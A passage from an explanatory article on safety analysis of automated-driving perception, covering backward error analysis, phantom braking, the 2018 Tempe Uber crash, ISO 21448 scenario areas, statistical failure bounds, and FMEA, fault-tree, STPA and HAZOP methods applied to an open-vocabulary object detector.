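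The analysis then works back through the system one component at a time, identifying all the input errors that would produce the dangerous output. In computer science, this set of errors is called the weakest precondition. It is easy to find for the planner, which doesn't brake while the tracker reports no vehicle. The tracker is harder because it keeps an object through short gaps and drops it only after a set number of consecutive misses. The tracker can compensate for the detector's misses but never adds any, so a dangerous interruption requires at least as many missed frames as the interruption lasts. Every dangerous sequence meets this condition, but so do some harmless ones. In this example, at 10 frames a second, 19 or more misses in 150 frames may cause a collision, but fewer can't.

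The derivation stops at the detector because nobody can work out from a neural network which images would make it miss a car 19 times, so engineers have to measure how often that pattern of misses occurs on recorded drives.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested the method in simulation on a complete driving system with a lidar detector. They suppressed between 23 and 27 consecutive detections at the worst moment of an approach and ran each test 100 times. Missing 23 frames caused no collisions, missing 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs, and missing 27 caused a collision in every run. The model had predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe, which was cautious because it assumed stronger acceleration than the car actually used. Even 23 missed frames may not be entirely safe, since zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%.

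In the same model, some errors that look serious have little effect. A car that brakes 14% too weakly throughout the approach overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm, and one that brakes 50% too weakly overshoots by less than 2 m, well within the 5 m gap. According to the braking formula, a detector would cause the 50% error if it judged the stopping point to be twice as far away as it is. In this situation, a box at the wrong distance is much less dangerous than no box, because the car keeps correcting its braking as it gets closer.

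MoSAFE works only if engineers can interpret what one component passes to the next. An open-vocabulary detector that gives a tracker a list of boxes meets this requirement. The method doesn't suit systems made up mainly of neural networks, such as vision-language-action models that turn images into movements, because their parts exchange vectors that nobody can read as a list of objects.

### Braking for nothing

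Czarnecki and Kuwajima list unintended hard braking as a hazard, since another vehicle may hit the car from behind, but they don't analyse it. Suppose the example car brakes as soon as its detector has reported an object in the lane in three consecutive frames. An invented object then affects the car after only three frames, compared with 23 for a miss. If the detector invents an object in 1% of frames, independently each time, the car brakes for an invented object about once in a million frames, or once every 28 hours of driving. But a single shadow that looks like a bicycle for a third of a second is enough to make it brake.

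The braking does harm only if another car is behind. Suppose one is following 20 m behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The gap shrinks by 1.5 m for every 1 m/s of speed that the first car loses. At 6 m/s², that is 9 m for each second of braking, so the cars collide if the braking lasts longer than about 2.2 seconds. If the first car releases its brakes when the invented object disappears, the object must last about 25 frames to cause a collision, roughly as long as a dangerous miss. If the first car always brakes to a standstill once it has started braking, the same detector error needs to last only three frames.

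Waiting for three frames also makes late braking more likely, because the car now needs three consecutive detections among the 23 frames before braking must start. If misses are independent and occur in 10% of frames, the chance that it doesn't get them is about two in a million. That is still small, but far higher than 0.1²³, the chance of missing the object in all 23 frames. Waiting for even more frames would prevent more needless stops, but it would also make the car brake late more often when it does need to stop.

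Needless braking also happens in real cars. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports of "phantom braking" by Tesla's camera-based driver assistance, but only as background. A real object in the next lane or a planning error could also make a car brake suddenly, so the braking alone doesn't show that the detector invented an object.

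### Injecting errors into simulated driving

Nascimento and colleagues compared the effects of different errors by altering the information that a simulated car's perception passed to its control software. The car had to cross a one-way street on which five other vehicles had right of way. The control software predicted gaps in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to pass through one. There were 8,695 valid runs without injected errors and 9,661 with them. The researchers call all six error types "hallucinations", although most hide, shift or delay real objects.

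The results are odds ratios. The odds of a collision are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one. These odds were about 0.01 when no errors were injected. An odds ratio of 5 means the error multiplied those odds by five.

| Error | What the control software received | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing vehicle was missing | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
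| Blind region | All vehicles in a strip 40° to 60° wide were missing | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
| Angular drift | Positions were rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
| Phantom | One vehicle did not exist | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
| Latency | Information was about 0.29 or 0.58 s old | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
| Linear drift | Distances to the junction were wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |

Missing an object was the most dangerous error in this test, but the ranking depends heavily on the situation. Missing or inventing the first crossing vehicle multiplied the odds by 6.09, while the same errors involving the third vehicle reduced them to 0.24 times the baseline. Rotating positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but no rotation to the left had a clear effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to features of the scene, such as traffic direction. The simulation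 also had no vehicle behind the car, so needless braking could not cause a rear-end collision. The table therefore doesn't show that invented objects are less than half as dangerous as missed ones on an ordinary road.

The study varied the probability of an error. At 1% and 5%, the odds of a collision did not differ clearly from the baseline, but they rose to 2.36 times the baseline at 10% and 8.53 times at 50%. The study also varied whether errors were intermittent, with a new random draw every 14.5 milliseconds, or permanent, with a single draw at the start of the run. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34 and permanent ones by 3.86.

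This comparison probably understates the danger of persistent errors, because most runs in the permanent group would have contained no injected error. At a probability of 10%, for example, nine out of ten would have had none. Averaged over the five probabilities tested (1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%), only about 18% of the permanent runs would have contained an error, yet this group had the higher odds of a collision.

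The study's other measure, the smallest distance between the car and a crossing vehicle, is harder to trust. It averaged 8.62 m in the baseline runs and 6.89 m in the permanent group. If the 82% of permanent runs without an error had matched the baseline, the group's average would have stayed above 7 m even if the distance in every other run had been zero. Either something besides the injected errors differed between the two groups, or more runs contained errors than the settings imply. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors were actually activated. The odds ratios don't have this problem, since they stayed near the baseline when errors were rare.

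### Changing labels in the Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that a series of errors can be dangerous even if the system never loses the object. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the NTSB's summary of the case, the road was dry and lit, and Uber's automated system was controlling the car.

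Investigators told the board that the experimental autonomous vehicle's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path" (Bus & Motorcoach News, *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), citing the NTSB, reports that the system changed its classification of her several times. Smart Cities Dive gives the labels as "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "other", although "pedestrian" doesn't fit the investigators' statement. According to *Blind Spot*, the system restarted its tracking with each new label, so it didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

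The car was travelling at 40 mph (18 m/s) shortly before the crash. To stop in time at a deceleration of 6 m/s², it had to start braking about 1.5 seconds before impact, so a detection at 5.6 seconds left about four seconds to spare. The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when firm braking could still have reduced the impact speed to about 8 m/s. But *Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically. The car slowed only gradually, and the safety driver, who was supposed to step in, was watching a video.

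In the Tempe crash, the software used the woman's label to predict her movement, and it discarded the evidence that she was moving each time the label changed. A wrong label that stayed the same might have done less harm. The same problem could arise with an open-vocabulary detector if its query list includes both "pedestrian" and "bicycle" and their scores are close. A tracker could avoid it by keeping an object's past positions when its label changes.

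Besides the weakness in labeling, the system didn't expect the woman to cross because she wasn't at a crosswalk, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is an insufficiency of specification. Uber claimed that its revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

### Why one performance target needs another

Once engineers know which errors are dangerous, they can set a performance target, which limits how often a component may make them. A target for one kind of error can lead to more errors of another kind, as Patel and Jung (2026) demonstrate with a lidar detector for cars in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. The detector is not open-vocabulary, but the problem arises for any detector with a threshold.

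Four separately trained networks each propose boxes, and the detector combines them. A box's uncertainty rises as the networks disagree more about it or as their confidence that it contains a car falls. Boxes above an uncertainty threshold don't reach the software that plans the car's path. The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each frame and averaged over all frames. The strictest limit Patel and Jung could test on their data was 1%.

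If a frame has four correct detections and one wrong one, the share of wrong detections is 20%. Rejecting the wrong one reduces the share to zero, but so does rejecting all five, because a frame with no accepted detections also counts as zero. A detector that never reports anything therefore meets the 1% limit on wrong detections. Some of the tests came close to this. Thresholds that were chosen under one condition and still met the limit under another kept at most 29% of the correct detections, so the planner would not have received the other cars that the detector had found.

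Patel and Jung conclude that a safety argument needs a second target, the minimum share of labelled cars whose detections must reach the planner. Engineers would derive both targets from the same acceptable level of risk and test the detector against them under the same conditions. Together, the targets would prevent a detector from passing by reporting everything or nothing.

Meeting a target in one condition doesn't guarantee meeting it in another. In one test, a threshold chosen in clear weather for a looser limit of 10% accepted 17% wrong detections in rain. The usual measure of how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections gave no warning, since it was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain. Wrong detections were simply more common in the rain scenes, and they were spread differently over the frames. (The rain scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not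 have been the only cause.)

Correlated errors also make the targets harder to verify. To show that a limit α holds, with a probability δ of wrongly concluding that it does, one needs at least

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent observations, even if none of them contains an error. For a limit of 1% and an error probability of 5%, that is 299 observations. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 labelled frames, which seems plenty, but they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Frames from one scene show the same cars in the same weather, so Patel and Jung argue that the scene should count as the independent observation unless someone shows otherwise. When they counted frames, 168 of their 240 tests showed either that a limit was met or that it was exceeded. When they counted whole recordings, only 5 did.

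Together, the two targets still don't limit how long an error lasts. Suppose 95% of labelled cars reach the planner, counted over all frames. The detector may be missing every car for an occasional frame, or missing one car in twenty for the whole approach. In the braking example, the occasional missed frames are harmless, but missing one car in twenty for the whole approach causes a collision in one approach out of twenty. The target for missed objects should therefore limit how often a car stays undetected for 23 consecutive frames, and the target for wrong detections should limit how often one lasts long enough to cause dangerous braking.

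## Known and unknown triggering conditions

A test can show that the example car misses few enough objects, but only in conditions like those of the test. The engineers may never have tested it with a kayak that has fallen off a roof rack, or with low sun on fresh tarmac. Under ISO 21448, they should also reduce the danger from such conditions, even if nobody has written them down.

### Four areas of scenarios

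The standard sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them. This gives four areas, shown here for the example car with its original five names:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: a tyre at dusk, which the detector missed in tests | Area 1: a stationary car in daylight, for which the example car brakes reliably |
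| Unknown | Area 3: a mattress, which nobody considered and the detector doesn't report | Area 4: a sofa, which nobody considered but the detector reports as a "cardboard box", so the car brakes |

ISO's 2019 forerunner of the standard explains how scenarios should move between these areas. When engineers discover that the car ignores mattresses, that scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. If they then improve the detector or restrict where the car may drive, it moves to Area 1. Discovery alone enlarges Area 2 without making the road safer. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) points out that the search also turns up many harmless scenarios from Area 4.

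The 2019 text suggests picturing the size of each area as the proportion of scenarios in it. This can mislead, because some scenarios occur far more often than others. Suppose engineers find and fix a hundred hazards that each occur once in a million hours of driving, or once in 10,000 hours combined. A single undiscovered hazard that occurs once in 1,000 hours is ten times as frequent as all of them together. *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary by ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, instead describes the aim as making the car sufficiently unlikely to encounter further unknown, unsafe scenarios.

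A scenario can count as unknown even if every condition in it is known. Adee names three cases: nobody has identified the triggering condition, somebody has identified it but not how the system responds, or several known conditions combine to produce an effect nobody expected.

A robot study shows how easily combinations of triggering conditions can be overlooked. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) built a database of potential triggering conditions from the categories in ISO 21448 and a British standard. The database divides weather into types such as rain, snow and fog, and each type into light, medium and heavy. They used it to analyse the emergency braking of a robot with four lidars that drives towards a fixed obstacle at 50 km/h. In this first round, they added only one condition at a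 time to keep causes easy to identify.

With the paper's values for reaction time and braking, the robot needs about 40 m to stop safely. If snowfall cuts its lidar range to 45 m, it can still stop in time. If a slippery road reduces its braking from 5 to 3.5 m/s², it needs 51 m, which is still within lidar range in clear air. If both happen at once, the robot detects the obstacle 6 m too late, even though it would pass a test of either condition alone. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 60 conditions form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three.

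### Known to whom?

"Known" in the four areas usually means known to the engineers and safety analysts. Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that one should also ask what is known to the vehicle and to each machine-learning model in it. For the people, the vehicle and the models alike, they distinguish unknown unknowns, which lie outside the available knowledge, from unknown knowns, which lie within it but go unrecognised.

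If a model detects a pedestrian in one frame and misses them in the next, that pedestrian is an unknown known for the model. The reason for the miss may be an unknown unknown for the engineers. A vehicle can also have unknown knowns. For example, its lidar might detect a pedestrian, but its software doesn't use that detection because it gives priority to a camera that missed them.

Suppose kayaks appear in the captioned web images used to train the example car's detector, but in none of the car's safety documents. The analysts know what kayaks are and that people carry them on car roofs, but they have never considered that one could end up in the car's lane, so the kayak is an unknown known for them. For the model, "known" can only mean that it responds correctly to the right query. It may well do so for "kayak", although most of its training images of kayaks probably show them upright on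 water. But the vehicle uses only the five names on its list, which don't include "kayak", so it receives either no report or a wrong name.

| Object in the lane | Analysts | Model | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kayak, with the original five names | Overlooked it | Probably responds to "kayak" | Gets no report, or a wrong name |
| A kayak, after someone has copied a thousand names from a benchmark | Overlooked it | Probably responds to "kayak" | Probably gets a report |
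| A new type of delivery robot, which the engineers have added to the list | Considered it | May never have had a training image of one | May get no report |

Madala and Do state that anything in the operational design domain that engineers don't know about also stays unknown to the vehicle and the model, because nobody will have designed for it. The second row contradicts this. The claim is more plausible when engineers choose the training images than when the images come from the web and nobody has looked through them. Madala and Do also weaken it by noting that a model can give correct outputs for things absent from its training data.

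The vehicle's behavior determines whether it hits the kayak, but justifying the car's release depends on what the analysts know. In the second row, they have no evidence about kayaks, even if the car would brake for every one.

### Does a wide vocabulary remove unknowns?

The second row also suggests an argument in favour of open-vocabulary detectors. A closed-set detector has no output for most of the things that can fall off a lorry, while an open-vocabulary detector might have a suitable name for nearly all of them. Using one should therefore shrink Area 3. The argument needs three premises:

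1. The model can recognise rare objects by name.
2. The query list covers the rare objects that occur on the road.
3. Someone has checked how well the detector performs on them.

OWL-ViT's results on rare classes are good evidence that models can recognise rare objects to some extent. But those results fall far short of what emergency braking requires, and a class that is rare in a benchmark may not appear on roads. A triggering condition also includes more than the object's type. Mütze and colleagues found that, with general queries, an object's location mattered more than what it was. A detector that can recognise kayaks may still miss one at the far end of a wet road, just as it may miss a car there.

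If engineers write the query list themselves, it will omit any rare objects they haven't thought of, and the vehicle can then miss those objects. They can avoid this by copying a large vocabulary or using a general query such as "object", but long lists can make detectors miss more and general queries can produce many false positives. A longer list could therefore make a harmless unknown scenario hazardous, for example if the vehicle stops detecting tyres in some kinds of light after someone adds 1,000 names.

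Scenarios involving kayaks stay unknown until someone tests the detector on them in the relevant conditions, however well it recognises kayaks. The same testing would make these scenarios known for a closed-set detector too, though that detector would probably perform worse.

By itself, a wide vocabulary can make more of the unknown scenarios harmless. In the standard's terms, the kayak scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 4, not to Area 1. This is a benefit because fewer people may be hurt. But the engineers can't identify the scenarios that moved, and some may have moved the other way. To claim the benefit in a safety argument, they would have to estimate how often the car fails in conditions that nobody has listed.

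### Searching for new conditions with a Bayesian network

Looking for failures that the known conditions don't explain can reveal unknown ones. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, developed a method for this at the engineering company Bosch. They tested it on a neural network that detects vehicles using data from four lidars on the roof of a car. The detector isn't open-vocabulary, but the method needs only its detections, the ground truth and labels for the conditions.

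The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others. The variables with arrows leading to a given variable are its parents. The probability of any combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its parents:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Experts drew the first version of the diagram. In it, a missed detection has three parents: occlusion (another object hides part of the vehicle), truncation (part of the vehicle lies outside the sensor's view) and reflection. Weather, road condition and illumination act through reflection. Adee and colleagues then estimated the probabilities by counting in 80% of the data. For missed detections, this means

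P(missed | conditions) = missed objects in these conditions / all objects in these conditions

Adee and colleagues used the remaining 20% of the data to find scenes that the diagram explains badly. Suppose the detector missed 2% of fully visible vehicles without reflections in the first part of the data. Missing such a vehicle in the second part then has a probability of 0.02. The p-value is the share of objects in the first part whose outcomes were at least as improbable, say 0.015. They counted an object as unusual if its p-value was below 0.05 and flagged a scene if more than 5% of its objects were unusual, so one such miss is enough to flag a scene with ten vehicles.

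The flagged scenes made up 3.68% of the test scenes on average, few enough for experts to inspect. The experts either attributed a scene to chance or suggested a condition missing from the diagram. They suggested new conditions for 33 of the 62 scenes flagged for missed detections. Some scenes had several, for a total of 90 occurrences of ten conditions. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions were the most common, with 20 each. Rarer ones included cars loaded on a trailer (5), construction (2) and a divider on the road (1). Eight of the occurrences were errors in the ground-truth labels rather than road conditions.

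Conditions suggested after looking at a failure may be wrong, so Adee and colleagues added some of them to the diagram and counted the flagged scenes again. If a new condition helps to explain the failures, the count should fall.

| Change to the diagram | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density influences missed detections | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density influences occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
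| Traffic density influences reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Type of road (highway or urban) influences missed detections | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity, such as parked or moving, influences missed detections | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation no longer influences missed detections | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

The experts had suggested vehicle activity 11 times, yet adding it made the diagram worse at explaining the misses. This is a good reason to test such suggestions and not just collect them. The result for the type of road says little, because the data included 199,645 points from highways and only 863 from urban roads. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the size of the dataset as about twenty thousand instances, which doesn't fit these figures.)

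A fall in flagged scenes also doesn't prove that a condition causes misses. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third, unrecorded variable might explain the effect of traffic density. They could test only conditions for which they had labels, so cars on a trailer remained an untested suggestion. Splitting the data at random can also put the same rare condition in both parts. The probabilities then already reflect that condition, and its failures may no longer look unusual.

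The conditions they found mostly concern ordinary vehicles in difficult circumstances, such as heavy traffic, where adding names to a query list would not help. The method counts a miss only if someone has labelled the object, so it could hardly have found an unfamiliar one. Using it with an open-vocabulary detector would therefore also require labels for objects that are not on the query list. Engineers could add the query's wording to the diagram as another possible influence.

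Repeating the process can add conditions to the list, but it doesn't give an estimate of how many are still missing. Adee and colleagues don't claim that repetition ever makes the diagram complete.

### Bounds from tests without failures

Statistics can put a limit on failures without identifying their causes. If a car fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

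(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that the car's failure rate is at most about 0.3%. This limit comes from the same formula that gave 299 observations for a limit of 1%, now solved for the limit.

The same reasoning applies to hours of driving if failures occur at a constant rate. A validation target is a value used to argue that the risk is acceptable, and ISO (2022) gives the example of "no hazardous behaviour" during an endurance run of a set number of hours. Showing that hazardous behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 hours would take a run of about 30,000 hours with no instance of it.

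The bound covers failures from every cause, including unknown ones, provided they occur as often in the trials as they will in use. It doesn't measure how often any particular cause leads to a failure. If a kayak lies in the lane on one drive in 100,000, the chance that 1,000 test drives include one is about 1%. The bound of 0.3% would still be correct if the car hit every kayak it encountered, because kayaks are so rare.

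To show that a detector misses at most 1% of each of the 1,203 kinds of object named in LVIS, an engineer would need about 300 independent trials per kind, or about 360,900 in all, without a single miss. Bounding the miss rate for rare objects as a whole would take only about 300 such trials, but the engineer would have to draw the objects at random from those found on real roads, in proportion to how often they appear there. Neither a list of names nor an image generator provides such a sample.

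### Estimating the share of unlisted causes

If a detector has already missed many objects, the record of those misses contains information about causes that haven't appeared yet. I. J. Good published a way to use it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose engineers have investigated 400 independent misses and assigned a cause to each. Some causes, such as low sun, account for dozens of misses, but 20 causes have appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next miss has a cause not yet on the list is

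causes seen once / all observed misses = 20 / 400 = 5%

This works because the engineers can treat each recorded miss as if it were the next one. If they removed each miss in turn and compared its cause with those of the other 399, the cause would be new in 20 of the 400 cases, because 20 causes appeared only once. The next miss should therefore have a new cause in about 5% of cases. The estimate is rough, since chance could easily have produced 15 or 25 causes that appeared only once, which would have given 3.75% or 6.25%.

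The 5% is a share of misses, not of drives. If the car has a dangerous miss once in 10,000 hours, and dangerous misses have the same mix of causes as other misses, it has a dangerous miss with an unlisted cause about once in 200,000 hours.

The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the causes. Here are four ways of sorting the same 400 misses:

| Grouping | Causes seen once | Estimated share of new causes |
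|---|---|---|
| The original list | 20 | 5% |
| Twelve of the 20 become one cause, "unusual object" | 8 | 2% |
| "Poor light" is split by light source and road surface, which creates 16 more causes seen once | 36 | 9% |
| Every miss has its own cause | 400 | 100% |

All four figures follow from the formula, but they measure different things. Under the second grouping, a miss caused by a kayak would count as another "unusual object", not as a new cause. An engineer who wanted a reassuring figure could get one by merging causes, without making the car any safer. To prevent this, the engineers should settle on the grouping before they count, preferably so that one repair deals with everything in a group. If adding "kayak" to the query list doesn't help the model detect ladders, the two belong in separate groups.

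The results of Adee and colleagues show how unreliable such an estimate can be. One of their ten conditions appeared only once among 90 occurrences, which would give an estimate of 1/90, or 1.1%. But several occurrences could come from the same scene, so they weren't independent. The experts also found no new condition in 29 of the flagged scenes. If each of those 29 had a unique cause, the estimate would be 30/119, or 25%. Good-Turing requires a cause for every miss, and finding the cause inside a neural network is often the hardest part.

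Both the bound and the estimate also assume that future misses will resemble the recorded ones. If all 400 misses date from summer and snow causes 30% of the misses in winter, at least 30% of the winter misses will have causes that aren't on the list, whatever the summer estimate was. Road conditions also change over longer periods, as Adee notes with the example of delivery robots. The detector itself changes when someone adds a name to the query list, and only new tests can show whether the old misses are still a guide to its failures.

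Engineers can check for such changes after release, a period that ISO covered in a separate clause added in 2022. If the estimate of 5% still holds, about 5 of the next 100 misses should have new causes. If 15 do, either conditions have changed or the original record was unrepresentative. Misses are hard to find, however, because a car in service has no ground truth. A missed kayak enters the record only if another sensor detects it, a driver reports it or the car hits it. The engineers would therefore learn least about objects that every sensor misses and the car happens to avoid.

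## Listing failure modes by structured analysis

Besides learning from accidents, engineers can work out in advance, from a description of the system, how it might fail. Safety engineers have several methods for this, most of them older than open-vocabulary detectors. Each method has a different starting point, which largely determines what the analysts overlook.

| Method | Analysts start from | They ask | They tend to miss |
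|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of components | How can each component fail, and what happens then? | Combinations of failures, and harm that occurs although every component works |
| Fault tree analysis | One dangerous event | Which combinations of causes could produce it? | Dangerous events that nobody chose to analyse |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | A diagram of who or what controls what | Which control actions would be dangerous, and why might they happen? | How often each one happens, and which images cause it |
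| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A model of the system and how each part should behave | What if a part departs from that intention? | Failures that occur although all the inputs are as intended |

### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA goes back to a US military procedure from 1949. Analysts list the components, write down how each one can fail and trace the effects. One line for the example car might read: the windscreen fogs up in front of the camera, the image loses contrast, the detector misses a tyre and the car doesn't brake.

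In the car industry's traditional version, the analysts then give each line three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is how likely the manufacturer's checks are to find the problem before customers get the car, with 10 meaning that they almost certainly won't. (It has nothing to do with detecting objects.) Multiplying the ratings gives the risk priority number:

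RPN = S × O × D

Suppose a missed tyre gets 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 6 for detection, while a flickering symbol on the driver's display gets 3, 9 and 6. Multiplying the scores gives 162 for both, although only the missed tyre can kill someone. In 2019, the American and German car industry bodies AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaced this multiplication with a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight.

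That change doesn't solve a problem with the occurrence rating, which suits worn parts better than detectors. A wheel bearing wears a little with every kilometre. From returned parts, the manufacturer can estimate what share of bearings will fail within 200,000 km, and the figure will be roughly right for most cars. Now suppose the detector misses 90% of tyres on wet roads at dusk and 0.1% of all others. Its average miss rate depends on where and when people drive:

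| Share of tyres encountered on wet roads at dusk | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

An occurrence rating based on the middle row is inaccurate both for wet evenings, when the car misses nine tyres out of ten, and for the rest of the year. It would also be wrong in a rainier country, even with the same detector.

The analysts can avoid this by making the condition part of the failure mode ("misses tyres on wet roads at dusk") and recording how often the condition occurs and how often the detector fails in it. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) goes further and uses a Bayesian network to model missed detections together with the conditions in a scene. The detector is almost certain to fail whenever there is a mattress in the lane, so the analysts only need to estimate how often a mattress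 is there.

### Fault trees

FMEA works from causes to effects, one failure at a time. In a fault tree, analysts start with a dangerous event, such as "the car hits a tyre", and write beneath it the events that could lead to it. They join these with AND if all of them are necessary and with OR if any one is enough, then do the same for each new event until they reach events they don't want to divide further. If the example car also had a lidar, hitting the tyre might require that the detector misses it AND the lidar misses it. The detector misses it if "tyre" is not on the query list OR the model proposes no region OR the score is too low.

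Analysts can also use the tree to calculate how often both sensors miss the same tyre. If each sensor misses 1% of tyres and the misses are independent, both miss the same tyre in 0.01% of cases. But suppose the sensors miss tyres only in heavy spray, which is present in 5% of cases, and each then independently misses 20% of tyres. Each sensor still misses 1% on average, but both miss the same tyre in 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2% of cases, twenty times as many. Analysts can include spray in the tree as a shared cause, but only if they have thought of it.

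Below "the score is too low", the tree ends. A pump has parts that can break, but nobody can divide a network's low score into smaller events with known probabilities. (MoSAFE, the analysis that works backwards from the vehicle, ends at the detector for a similar reason.)

### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA for accidents in which no component need have failed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. They then consider four ways in which each control action can be dangerous. For the brakes of the example car, these are:

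- The car doesn't brake for a mattress.
- It brakes hard on an empty road.
- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brakes too soon.

Finally, the analysts look for reasons, including ones in which no part is broken. Suppose the planning software is allowed to drive over anything labelled "cardboard box", and the detector gives a mattress that label. The detector reports an object in the lane, as required, and the planner follows its rule, but the car hits the mattress. An FMEA that treated the detector and the planner separately could easily miss this.

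The diagram can also include people outside the car, such as the engineer who edits the query list. Adding a name to the list is then a control action, and it is dangerous if nobody repeats the tests afterwards. An FMEA of the car's parts would not include this action because the engineer is not one of those parts.

STPA can identify "the detector reports no mattress" as a reason for not braking, but analysts need further knowledge to say in which scenes this will happen. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) applies STPA to identify such triggering conditions.

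### Guide words for an open-vocabulary detector

A hazard and operability study, which engineers developed for chemical plants in the early 1970s, uses short prompts called guide words. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives an example in which a valve is the item, flow is the parameter and "too much" is the guide word. A team from several disciplines discusses what too much flow would do, then moves on to the next combination.

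The same paper points out that the standard guide words don't cover the tasks of an automated vehicle, so analysts have to adapt them. *SaSeVAL* (2021), a method for testing vehicle safety and security, uses "no", "unintended", "too early", "too late", "less", "more", "inverted" and "intermittent". *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) adapts a related method to a robot in breast screening, where a wrong value can mean misread sensor data or excessive force on a patient.

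The table below applies seven guide words to the input image, query list and output of the example car's detector. Italics mark entries that a closed-set detector would not normally have.

| Guide word | Image | Query list | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The frame is black | *The list is empty* | No report, although a tyre lies in the lane |
| More | Low sun overexposes the road | *The list has 1,000 extra names, and the detector finds fewer tyres* | The box is twice as wide as the tyre |
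| Less | A tyre at dusk barely stands out from the asphalt | No name fits a mattress | The tyre's score is 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5 |
| As well as | *A cardboard box has the word "bicycle" printed on it* | *The query is "a photo of a tyre" instead of "tyre"* | A report of the tyre and an invented bicycle |
| Part of | A parked car hides half of a pedestrian | *"Cardboard box" has become "cardboard"* | A report of only one of two cardboard boxes |
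| Other than | A van has a life-size picture of a pedestrian on its side | *The list belongs to a different task, such as parking* | A mattress reported as a "cardboard box" |
| Late | The frame arrives half a second late | *A new list takes effect only after the car has passed the roadworks* | The first report of a tyre comes 24 frames after it enters view |

Six of the seven entries for the query list are in italics. The exception is the missing name for a mattress, because a closed-set detector may have no class for mattresses either. The entry about the printed word is a suspicion that the engineers would have to test on their own model. A model trained on captioned images might match the word on the box with the query "bicycle". A late list cannot occur in the example car, whose list never changes during a drive, but it could occur if a language model wrote the list at run time.

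None of the output entries is in italics. Accepting free text adds new causes of failure, but the box, name and score that the detector reports can be wrong only in the same ways as a closed-set detector's. Engineers who already have such a study for a closed-set detector could therefore keep much of the output column, but would have to write the query column from scratch.

The table also omits some causes of failure, and adding more guide words wouldn't fix this. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that a HAZOP assumes problems arise only from deviations from the intended design. But the detector may miss the tyre even when the image is sharp and the list is exactly as the engineers intended. Mütze and colleagues found that moving an object to another part of the road could be enough to cause a miss. A tyre can lie anywhere on the road,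 so no position counts as a deviation. The table would therefore show the miss in the output column without a cause in the other two.

The results also depend on who takes part. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that there is no systematic way to adapt guide words to a new field, and that the number of combinations grows very rapidly if the team considers too many deviations or goes into too much detail.

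### CV-HAZOP and its test against datasets

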